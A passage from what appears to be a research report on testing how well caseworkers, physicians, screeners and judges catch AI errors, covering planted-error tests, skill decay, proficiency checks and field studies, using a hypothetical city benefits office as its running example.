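The reviewing officers checked about 60 lists a day in their normal work, but were no better than people who had never done it. Officers with longer service were no more accurate than the others. With only 24 officers, the experiment could have missed a weak benefit of long service, but a strong one is unlikely. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%, so the office had some very good reviewers, but it couldn't have identified them by length of service.

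The examiners' 21-point lead is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that training works, because people weren't randomly assigned to become examiners. The office had no formal selection test, but people who were good with faces may still have been more likely to take the job or stay in it. The examiners also discussed cases with one another and got feedback, which other research has found to help. They picked the wrong face less often than the other groups, but missed a face that was present just as often.

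In benchmark tests, the software put the right person among its top eight faces about 90% of the time. White and colleagues pointed out that if the officer then decides correctly only half the time, the complete process is roughly half as accurate as advertised. Face recognition has improved a great deal since 2015, but the participants in the 2025 experiment by Hua and colleagues still couldn't reliably correct their system's mistakes.

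### When advice fits a stereotype

An official might also use good judgement about some people but not others. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. A caseworker who accepts wrong "suspect" marks on migrant workers but questions them on everyone else could still have a respectable detection rate overall.

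Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands. In the second, the 904 participants followed advice more when it fitted a stereotype about the group it concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert, with no measurable difference between the two. The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. That experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, and officials in another country, or at a time without such a scandal, might behave like the earlier participants.

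The city could easily use this method by giving two randomly chosen groups of caseworkers the same claim with the same wrong mark, changing only the claimant's name.

### Separating skill with AI from skill alone

Since unaided skill predicted so little in Yu's study, working well with AI may be a separate ability. Riedl and Weidmann tested this in 2025 with item response theory, a method that examination boards use to estimate each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. In the simplest version, someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, and the chance rises with ability. This lets researchers compare people fairly even if some had harder questions.

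*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes a statistical model that includes the AI's ability and gives each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with the AI. Treating these two abilities as distinct improved the model's expected predictions by 50.9 points on a standard statistical scale, about five times the margin of error of 10.2, which is strong evidence that one number per person isn't enough.

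Given this result, the city can't assume that a ranking of its caseworkers by their unaided decisions will hold once they have the software. Unaided skill may still matter, because two distinct abilities can be closely related, as height and weight are.

Riedl and Weidmann also found that theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or intends, predicted how well people worked with AI but not how well they worked alone. For people with a theory of mind score of zero, access to AI had an estimated effect of −0.07, which the 2026 paper interprets as no benefit. But the interval runs from −0.84 to 0.70, so the effect could be a sizeable benefit or a sizeable harm. Theory of mind also seems more likely to help someone who has a conversation with a chatbot than a caseworker who sees only the word "suspect".

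### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

Employers who can't pick good operators from their CVs may hope to train them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

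Examiners graded the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The physicians given error-free recommendations named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group.

These averages include the three cases with good advice, so they understate the effect of the wrong advice. If the cases were equally hard and the second group also got 90.5% right where the advice was good, it must have got about 62% right where the advice was wrong. The physicians could still often reach the right answer despite wrong advice, but the course had not fully protected them. Some may have avoided errors because they never looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*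 reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

The trial can't show what effect the course had, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have done just as well or much worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in which all 60 participants were also trained first. An employer could fairly cite these trials against the claim that a trained operator is safe, but not for or against buying the course.

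In a follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi et al., 2026), 72 trained physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and a score for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

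The traffic light's colour came from the average rating of three other language models, so it effectively gave the physicians a second opinion on each recommendation as well as a reminder to be careful. They may have read the recommendations more critically, or they may have switched from trusting one AI to trusting three. The difference would matter in a case where all the models make the same mistake.

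To compare a course with a change to the screen, the city would need to randomise both. It could divide its 60 caseworkers into four groups of 15, give one the course, one the new screen, one both and one neither, and then test everybody on the same claims. Groups this small would reveal only large effects, but the city would learn whether the course added anything for people who already had the new screen.

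The content of the training probably matters as much as its length. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier face matching experiment by Fysh and Bindemann. Participants first completed a round in which every AI prediction was right, and received feedback on their own performance. Afterwards they relied on the AI more and made more errors when it was wrong. A supplier's demonstration on hand-picked claims could likewise lead a caseworker to rely too much on the AI. Training that includes some wrong marks from the AI, and tells her when she has missed one, should be safer.

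Practice at the task itself may also help. In the fact-checking research by Jain and colleagues, people's unaided accuracy rose with practice from 75.1% to 82.7%, though the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to practise.

### What the screen shows

In the same research, Jain and colleagues compared ways to present AI advice to people checking whether sentences written by an AI were accurate. One group worked unaided, and nine others each saw a different version of an AI assistant's work, such as its search results, the quotations it had selected, its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence. The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

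People who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict together judged 86% of the sentences correctly when the assistant was right, compared with 71.3% unaided. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help. An assistant that showed only search results and quotations raised accuracy to 79.3% when the verdict it withheld was right. When that verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided, a difference that could be due to chance. This was the only version that helped people when the assistant was right without harming their accuracy when it was wrong.

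The equivalent for the benefits office would be software that shows the caseworker the tax record and the employer's letter but leaves out the word "suspect". This advantage may not last, because it disappeared once people had more practice.

Jain and colleagues also had the AI decide alone when it was confident, so that people handled only the 280 sentences where it wasn't. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. Together, the AI and people were right on 89.3% when the people were unaided and 91.3% when they had the search results and quotations. This is one of the clearest examples of people and AI doing better together than either alone, although it took the majority vote of several people on each sentence. With one person per sentence, accuracy would be just under 90%, based on the published figures, which is still better than the AI alone. But if the city divided its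 work this way, nobody would review the claims on which the software was confident but wrong.

Even a single number on the screen can change how people use advice. Kokje and colleagues had 94 students match faces with a real AI that was right about 93% of the time. In different rounds, they told the students that its accuracy was 95%, that it was 70%, or that it was unknown. For a typical student and pair of faces, the researchers' statistical model implies the following results:

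| What students heard about the AI | Correct decisions when the AI was right | Correct decisions when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% accurate | 95% | 73% |
| 70% accurate | 94% | 79% |
| Accuracy unknown | 95% | 80% |

Overall accuracy didn't differ measurably between the three groups, because the AI was seldom wrong. But seeing a high accuracy figure for the AI seems to have made people less willing to contradict it. If the city prints the supplier's accuracy claim at the top of every file, its caseworkers may catch fewer of the AI's errors.

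Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports research in which both physicians and the public deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane concludes that radiologists should complete their own reading before they open the AI's.

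### Applying the results to a real office

In real work, wrong advice is usually much rarer than in most of these experiments.

| Experiment | Participants | Wrong advice | Source of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 cases (30%) | researchers, presented as AI |
| Taib and colleagues | 10 screening readers | 28 of 60 cases (47%) | commercial AI |
| Qazi and colleagues, 2025 | 22 physicians with flawed advice | 3 of 6 cases (50%) | ChatGPT-4o with planted errors |
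| Jain and colleagues | about 72 online participants per version | about 40% of the 280 sentences | AI built for the study |
| Hua and colleagues | 129 online participants | 6 of 78 cases (8%) | simulated face recognition |
| Kokje and colleagues | 94 students | about 7% | real face recognition |

Researchers include many errors in these tests because six cases with three errors reveal something about how a physician handles them, whereas measuring this at one error per hundred cases would take days. But the overall score from such a test is not a forecast of accuracy at work, because it depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose a caseworker accepts 90% of the software's correct recommendations and rejects 60% of its incorrect ones. On a test where half the recommendations are wrong, she gets 75% of the claims right, compared with the software's 50%. In the office, where one recommendation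 in ten is wrong, the same two rates give her 87%, which is less than the software's 90%.

An operator's detection rate might also change with how often the AI is wrong. White and colleagues cite laboratory research in which people checking identity photographs missed more mismatches when only 10% of the pairs were mismatched. They mention an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, and expect officers to do worse at work than on their test, where half the lists contained a match. A detection rate from an experiment with frequent errors is therefore more likely to be too high than too low as an estimate of how operators will perform at work.

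Short sessions and inexperienced participants make predictions even harder, and the direction of the error is less clear in this case. The face matching task by Hua and colleagues took about 22 minutes, and most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. People who work with a system for months could learn where it fails, as Berger and colleagues hope, or they could stop checking its advice.

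AI systems change faster than researchers can publish. Newer models have followed ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5.1 since the trials with physicians, and a newer model will make different mistakes, probably fewer of them. A hospital therefore can't use the physicians' scores to predict how its own doctors will do with the model it buys next year. But it can reuse the trials' design with its own staff, its own cases and the version of the system they will use.

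## Job simulations, proficiency checks and planted errors

An office that repeats one of these experiments with its own staff learns how they did on one occasion, with one version of the software. In some jobs where mistakes can kill people, employers keep testing staff for as long as they do the work. Airline pilots take simulator checks, forensic examiners compare faces whose identities the test organiser knows, and airports add images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

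### Pilots who have to keep passing

The US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *Proficiency checks* requires an airline captain to have passed a proficiency check within the past 12 months, in the type of aircraft she will fly. She must also have passed a check or completed an approved simulator course within the past six months. Other pilots can substitute training for their checks.

During the check, which can take place in a simulator, the pilot performs the procedures and manoeuvres on an official list. If she fails one, the examiner may train her during the check and have her repeat it, along with any others the examiner thinks necessary. If she still can't perform satisfactorily, the airline can't use her on its flights until she passes a check. A good score on one manoeuvre therefore doesn't make up for failing another.

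Examiners also have to qualify. According to the Federal Register's *Removal of Check Pilot Medical Certificate Requirement* (2024), the FAA approves check pilots who have, among other things, a "demonstrated ability to evaluate" other pilots. A benefits office could easily overlook this step, but a manager who grades caseworkers on how well they find wrong marks should first show that he can find them himself.

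Pilots also need recent practice. The US federal regulation *Pilot qualification* (eCFR) requires a pilot to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, which can be done in a suitable simulator. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports a similar rule for US nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts per quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume. Every licensed operator also takes an annual operating test.

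Airlines have no comparable group of pilots who skip the checks, so it is hard to measure how much the checks themselves add to safety. But the city could copy, at little cost, what airlines do when a pilot fails. A caseworker who missed too many wrong marks would practise on similar claims and retake that part of the test. Until she passed, a colleague would countersign her decisions.

### Faces with a known answer

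Forensic face examiners compare images, such as a still from a shop's camera and a custody photograph, and report whether they show the same person. In real cases they may never find out whether they were right. Proficiency tests therefore use pairs of images for which the organiser knows the correct answers. Examiners compare the images with their usual methods, and the organiser scores their conclusions. Examiners often answer on a scale from strong support for "same person" to strong support for "different people", so the organiser can distinguish a confident mistake from a hesitant one.

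The rules for testing laboratories are looser than those for pilots. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for these laboratories, requires each one to compare its results with those of other laboratories where suitable comparisons exist, and to act if its results fall short. It sets no pass mark for individual examiners and no fixed interval between tests. If two colleagues discuss a pair of test images before answering, the result reflects their laboratory's process more than either person's skill.

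The evidence that such tests are useful is mostly indirect. The passport experiment by White and colleagues shows that a test with known answers can identify good reviewers when length of service can't. It doesn't show whether repeated testing improves reviewers' performance.

### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Threat image projection is the closest model for a benefits office, because it tests people during their ordinary work. The system adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a prohibited item, such as a gun, knife or bomb, to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener inspecting the images doesn't know which ones will contain an added item. When she suspects a prohibited item, she presses a button, and the screen immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, she inspects the image again without it. If it wasn't, staff search the bag.

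The idea of testing people with planted errors predates airport security. Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later* traces its principles to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. The US Transportation Security Administration's *Threat Image Projection* describes using the test results to evaluate individuals and shape their training.

Fictional items usually appear in 1% to 4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate, the share of fictional items they find, falls below a threshold. These screeners often have to complete the training and requalify before they return to the X-ray machine. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

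The researchers analysed about 1.2 million projections seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' projection scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to get real prohibited items past security. Screeners found 79% of these items. Screeners whose projection scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the auditor's item. For an average screener, that would mean finding about 85% of the items instead of 79%. An earlier study by other researchers found a moderate correlation in one set of data and none in another.

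The scores therefore help to separate better screeners from worse ones, but they overstate how many real weapons people find. Screeners had a higher hit rate on projections than on covert tests, probably because some projected images are unrealistically easy. Hit rates also rose over the four years, but the researchers couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had got to know the images.

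This airport's system had another weakness, which matters even more for the benefits office. It recorded hits and misses but gave no usable count of false alarms, because screeners also stop bags for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid. If the city copied the system exactly, Ines would score best of the three caseworkers, because her record would not show how many right marks she rejects. The city would also have to check a sample of her decisions on right marks.

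### Why a test full of errors flatters people

Airports plant images partly because real bombs are rare. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. One cause is that people who rarely see a wrong mark reasonably want more evidence before they reject one.

The formulas for sensitivity and threshold show how large the effect can be. Suppose a caseworker is as good as Vera at telling right marks from wrong ones (d′ = 2.13) and always sets her threshold to minimize mistakes.

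| Share of marks that are wrong | Wrong marks she catches | Right marks she rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 14% |
| 10% | 51% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 14% | 0.1% |

She is equally able to tell right marks from wrong ones in every row. Real people won't adjust so precisely, and Vera herself catches 60% of the wrong marks when one mark in ten is wrong. But if an office tested this caseworker on claims with half the marks wrong, it would record a detection rate of 86%, although she would catch only 38% in a job where one mark in twenty is wrong.

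The city can make wrong marks about as rare in the test as they are at work, but the test must then be much longer. Or it can use more errors, record how often she rejects right marks, and calculate d′, a measure of how well she tells wrong marks from right ones. This should predict her performance at work better than the detection rate does. Even d′ will be too high if she stops opening the files at work because errors are rare there.

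Planting errors also makes errors more common. Airports do this partly to keep screeners alert. In the benefits office, it could raise the detection rate for real errors, but caseworkers might also reject more correct marks, which would delay some families' rent. If the city stopped planting errors, it could not assume that caseworkers would keep detecting errors at the measured rate.

### How quickly skill fades

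How often the city should retest its caseworkers depends on how quickly they lose a skill. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 results from 53 articles about people who had learned something and then not used it. Performance hardly changed within a day. After more than a year it was about 1.4 standard deviations lower, so the average person scored below roughly 92% of the group's scores right after training. (The article itself says that people performed at less than 92% of their earlier level, which is a different and much milder claim.)

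The estimate for more than a year comes from only three results, and losses didn't grow steadily. They averaged about 1.5 standard deviations after one to two weeks but 0.65 after one to three months, probably because the studies used different tasks. The comparison between kinds of task is more useful to the city, because deciding claims is a cognitive task in which accuracy matters most. Losses were larger on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, and about three times as large when researchers measured accuracy instead of speed.

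More recent reviews don't give the city a timetable either. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a review of 457 reports, estimates that people lose half their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months without practice. But it covers only skills with a physical component. Tatel (2023) explains in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* that this rules out tests in which people only recite a procedure or recognise the right answer. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which is closer to office work, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship between the loss and time. The city would have to retest its own caseworkers after different intervals to find out how quickly they forget.

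All of these reviews cover people who stopped practising, but a caseworker with AI still handles claims every day. Airline pilots are in a similar position, since they fly often but leave much of the work to automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. Their skills at reading instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand were mostly intact, although only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the relevant automation off.

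The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that the automation normally did for them. Without the navigation computer, only one of the 16 completed the flight without a significant navigation error. The researchers also gave them a faulty altimeter and disabled the warning system. All 16 said that something was wrong, but only 11 visibly checked another altimeter, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. A caseworker could similarly notice that a claim looks odd and still fail to open the document that would explain it.

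Seven pilots said that their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the failures no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. An office that reuses the same test claims every year could have the same problem. But the experiment had no earlier results for these pilots, so it can't show how much skill they had lost or whether automation was the cause.

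Gan and Gan add an economic reason to expect such losses. In their model, staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker, and the organisation decides how much practice to pay for. With a better checker, human skill adds less while the checker works, so the organisation pays for less practice. In their simulation, the organisation with the best checker finds 99.3% of errors while the checker works and 21.5% when it first fails. With the weakest checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. These numbers depend on assumed costs and rates of forgetting, so the city can't use them as forecasts, but they show why good results with the software aren't evidence that caseworkers could manage without it.

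Retraining after a failure may come too late. Suppose caseworkers need a skill level of 1 to cope without the software, lose 10% of their skill each month, and benefit from new training only from the fourth month after an outage begins. To stay skilled enough until then, they must start at 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37. Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor operators' rules to require a minimum amount of checking without automation, regular unaided tests, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum.

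### What 16 out of 20 can show

Suppose the city plants 20 wrong marks among a caseworker's claims and she rejects 16. Her estimated detection rate is 80%, but with so few errors, that estimate depends heavily on luck. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 58% to 92%, so she could be nearly as good as anyone in the office or could miss about two wrong marks in five.

If the city plants two errors a day among her sixty claims, close to the rate at airports, a more precise estimate takes a long time.

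| Who | Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One caseworker | 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% | 10 |
| One caseworker | 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% | 50 |
| One caseworker | 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% | 200 |
| A team of 40 | 800 | 640 | 77% to 83% | 10 |

In two weeks, the city can learn a lot about its team but not much about any one caseworker. The team's result is precise only for errors like those in the test. If all 40 caseworkers see the same 20 claims and those claims happen to be easy, the test will overestimate the team's performance, and testing more people on the same claims won't correct that.

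Chance can determine whether an individual caseworker passes. If the pass mark is 16 of 20 planted errors, someone whose true detection rate is 80% will fail 37% of the time, and someone whose true rate is 70% will pass 24% of the time. Even if all 40 caseworkers had a true rate of 80%, the city should expect one of them to catch 12 or fewer and nearly three to catch 19 or 20. In that case, a manager who praised the top scorers and retrained the bottom one would be responding to chance.

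Airports have the same difficulty. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining enough results before judging a screener. Buser and colleagues calculated how many images this takes, using reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in performance. About 100 images gave a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for comparing groups. When the result has consequences for the person, they advise at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. Averaged over the four years studied, screeners needed 214 images to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9.

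The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes with the length of a test. If the original test has a reliability of r, a test k times as long has a reliability of

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With 20 errors instead of 100, k is 0.2, and the reliability falls from 0.7 to about 0.32. If caseworkers differed as much as screeners do, about two thirds of the variation between their scores on a 20-error test would be noise. The test could still prompt a conversation or extra practice, but it would be a poor basis for dismissing someone.

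The city could instead wait for the software to make its own mistakes. If the software errs in 5% of cases, a caseworker would encounter 20 errors on average in 400 ordinary cases, though the actual number could easily be 12 or 28. To encounter 100 errors on average, she would need 2,000 cases. She could get through 400 cases in about a week, but it would be more work to find out which of the software's marks were wrong, because somebody would have to establish the right answer in all 400.

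Accurate scores also require a large sample. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 errors and 100 error-free cases measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25, if people catch half the errors and raise false alarms on 5% of the error-free cases. With 400 error-free cases, the standard error falls to 0.16. The extra cases help because 100 error-free cases produce only about five false alarms, too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely.

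### Planting errors without harming claimants

A planted error has to resemble mistakes that the software makes. The city could collect wrong marks from appeals and earlier audits, and reproduce them in similar claims. If it reversed marks at random, many of the errors would be so absurd that anyone would notice them. The test also measures only how well caseworkers detect the kinds of error that the city plants. If those errors all come from outdated tax records, the score doesn't show whether caseworkers would notice a mistake about someone who is paid in cash.

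The test claims also become less useful over time. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more images, especially the easy ones, when the average hit rate approaches 90%. Above that level, most screeners score so highly that the test barely distinguishes between them. Hit rates at the airport rose even though it replaced at least 10% of its images every year.

The city then has to choose between inventing a claimant and changing the mark on a real claim. With an invented claimant, no one can lose rent money, but the city has to create realistic tax records, a tenancy agreement and letters. A real claim is already convincing, but a family is waiting for the result. The office system would therefore have to hold back any payment or letter once the caseworker decided. It would then reveal the test, restore the software's original mark and return the claim to her for a new decision, much as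 the airport system shows the bag without the weapon. The city should test this step before using it on real claims. The EDPS checklist allows injected anomalies only if they don't affect individuals. The office should also keep test decisions out of its ordinary statistics and out of any data that the supplier uses to improve the software.

Caseworkers should know that tests happen, but not when, because an announced test shows only how they work when they expect one. The tests also give immediate feedback, which is valuable in itself because ordinary work provides so little.

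To learn what the software contributes, the city can give caseworkers comparable claims with and without it. Without the software there are no marks to reject, so the signal in this comparison is a claim that the office should hold. Gan and Gan propose also scoring the software alone and comparing the squares of d′. If the caseworker and the software have independent information and she uses both fully, the square of their combined d′ equals the sum of their separate squares. A caseworker with an unaided d′ of 1.5 and software with a d′ of 2 would together reach 2.5, since 2.25 + 4 = 6.25. If she reaches only 2.1 with the software, they may be relying on the same evidence, or she may be deferring to it. Part of the gap could also arise because a mark of "suspect" or "sound" gives her less information than a graded score.

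After an update, a caseworker's old test result applies to software the office no longer uses. Pilots' checks are specific to a type of aircraft for the same reason. The FAA can relax the requirements for closely related aircraft if the airline shows that safety is equivalent, and the city could do something similar. It might retest a few caseworkers on the changed marks after a minor update, but it should retest everyone after a change of data source, using planted errors based on the new version's mistakes.

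### Deceiving staff and teaching them to spot tests

Planted errors deceive people, if only for a few minutes. A caseworker who believes she is helping a family may resent learning that the family doesn't exist, and she may suspect that her employer wants to catch her out. The city can reduce the deception by explaining the programme in advance, including how it will use the results. Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied knew that the system was monitoring their performance. Knowing about the programme doesn't remove the pressure, though, especially if a score affects someone's pay. Short tests are also unreliable, so the city has both practical and ethical reasons to use the early results only for training.

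The other objection is that staff learn to recognise the tests, and there is good evidence that this can happen. Buser and colleagues cite earlier research which found that screeners at one airport considered about a third of the images unrealistic, and that screeners sometimes recognise projections because they look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that artificial-looking images could undermine the method. In an office, a planted claim might stand out because it has an odd reference number or a letter without a scanned signature.

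Screeners' scores on artificial images predicted how well they found real items in covert tests, which suggests that they had learned more than how to spot artificial images. Recognition probably inflates the scores without making them useless. Screeners who see threats only as artificial images may also wrongly assume that a bag is safe when the system tells them it contains no such image. Similarly, a caseworker who rejected a mark and saw no message about a test might conclude that the mark was right after all.

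Covert tests are the best defence against both problems. Auditors could submit invented claims through the city's public website, choosing ones that the software is likely to mark wrongly on its own. These claims would reach caseworkers the same way as real ones, with nothing added to the screen. They cost more to prepare, so the city could afford only a few. But if caseworkers caught 90% of the planted errors and only half of the software's errors on the auditors' claims, the city would know not to rely on the 90% figure.

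## Field studies, decision records and accident inquiries

The city's 40 caseworkers decide about 2,400 real claims every working day, under their usual targets and interruptions. These decisions show how caseworkers behave when nobody is testing them. But the office often doesn't know which marks were wrong, and it can't easily tell whether a caseworker decided badly because she lacked skill, time or a reason to care.

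### Call screeners who saw miscalculated scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county will investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. The score reflects the chance that the county will later remove a child from home or receive another report about the family. If the removal score is 18 or more, a screener needs a supervisor's approval to leave the report uninvestigated.

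The county later discovered that faulty database queries had been entering zeros for parts of some families' histories, so the tool had shown some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores screeners saw with the scores the tool should have shown. The data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the launch. Researchers could hardly have run this as an experiment, because it would have meant giving screeners false information about children in possible danger.

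The screeners clearly used the tool. They investigated about 45% of all reports both before and after its launch, but among reports with a correctly calculated removal score of 18 or more, the share rose from 58% to 71%. But they didn't follow the tool blindly. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families offered services in more than half of the cases with scores that were too low and in 15% of the rest.

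The screeners did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool flagged as mandatory and 57% of those it flagged only because of the fault, so they rejected false flags only somewhat more often than flags in general. Below the highest scores, they showed little sign of noticing overestimates.

These errors may have been unusually easy to correct. The screeners had heard the call and could look up the family's history in the county's records, while the tool received zeros. A mistake in the records would have misled both the screeners and the tool. Screeners could also have decided a case correctly without noticing that the score was wrong, because an alarming call could have been enough. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores with what the tool would have calculated from correct data, and that calculation can also be wrong about a child.

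The screeners corrected many individual cases but apparently did not identify the fault that caused the errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners might have found it if the tool had displayed the values behind each score. They also point out that these screeners had learned to decide without a score. Screeners who start with the tool may not develop the same ability, and the study has no data on them.

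### Judges who had other goals

In 2002, Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences. The state recommended that judges keep the lowest-risk quarter of eligible defendants out of jail or prison, or at least shorten their time there. Judges could ignore this recommendation.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, first compared defendants whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off. These defendants were nearly alike except for the recommendation, so a jump in sentences at the cut-off must come mostly from the recommendation. Those who just qualified for leniency were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendations influenced judges, but judges still diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion.

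The researchers then compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the change. Overall incarceration stayed the same, and they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac also report no detectable gain in public safety.

Part of the explanation is that judges were often lenient with young defendants, who tend to have high risk scores. If judges had followed every recommendation, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 points relative to older ones, but it rose by only 4. If the only aim is to prevent crime, a judge who gives a 20-year-old probation despite a high score has made a mistake. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, and by that standard she may have decided well. Similarly, before the city counts overrides as errors, it would have to decide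 whether a caseworker may pay a doubtful claim immediately because the family faces eviction the next day.

In interviews, many judges said that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge's career than jailing someone who wouldn't have. Judges appeared to use the scores less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that judges didn't find them useful. The judges may have been right, because even under ideal conditions, the predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. The sentencing data can't show how much of the judges' behaviour came from skill, values or fear of bad publicity.

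### Doctors' unaided performance after AI arrived

The third study is about what happens to people's skill when the AI is off. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to detect adenomas in late 2021. From then on, the AI was on or off depending on the date.

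The study compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre once the AI was in use. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

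That is a large drop in a measure that matters to patients, but the AI may not have caused it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The doctors may have had different patients or less time for each one, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, gives seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

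A loss of unaided skill alone also does not easily explain the results on days with AI. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. They may have become less attentive on all days, but a change in patients or pace would produce the same pattern.

Most of the drop came from the five women among the 19 doctors. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The two centres that started with the highest rates also had the largest drops. Doctors there may have had the most skill to lose, or their first three months may have been unusually good. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

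In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the drop but disputed what it meant. They argued that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and focus on other parts. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

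A Norwegian trial has since found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth, not always an adenoma) of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After the trial removed AI |
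|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

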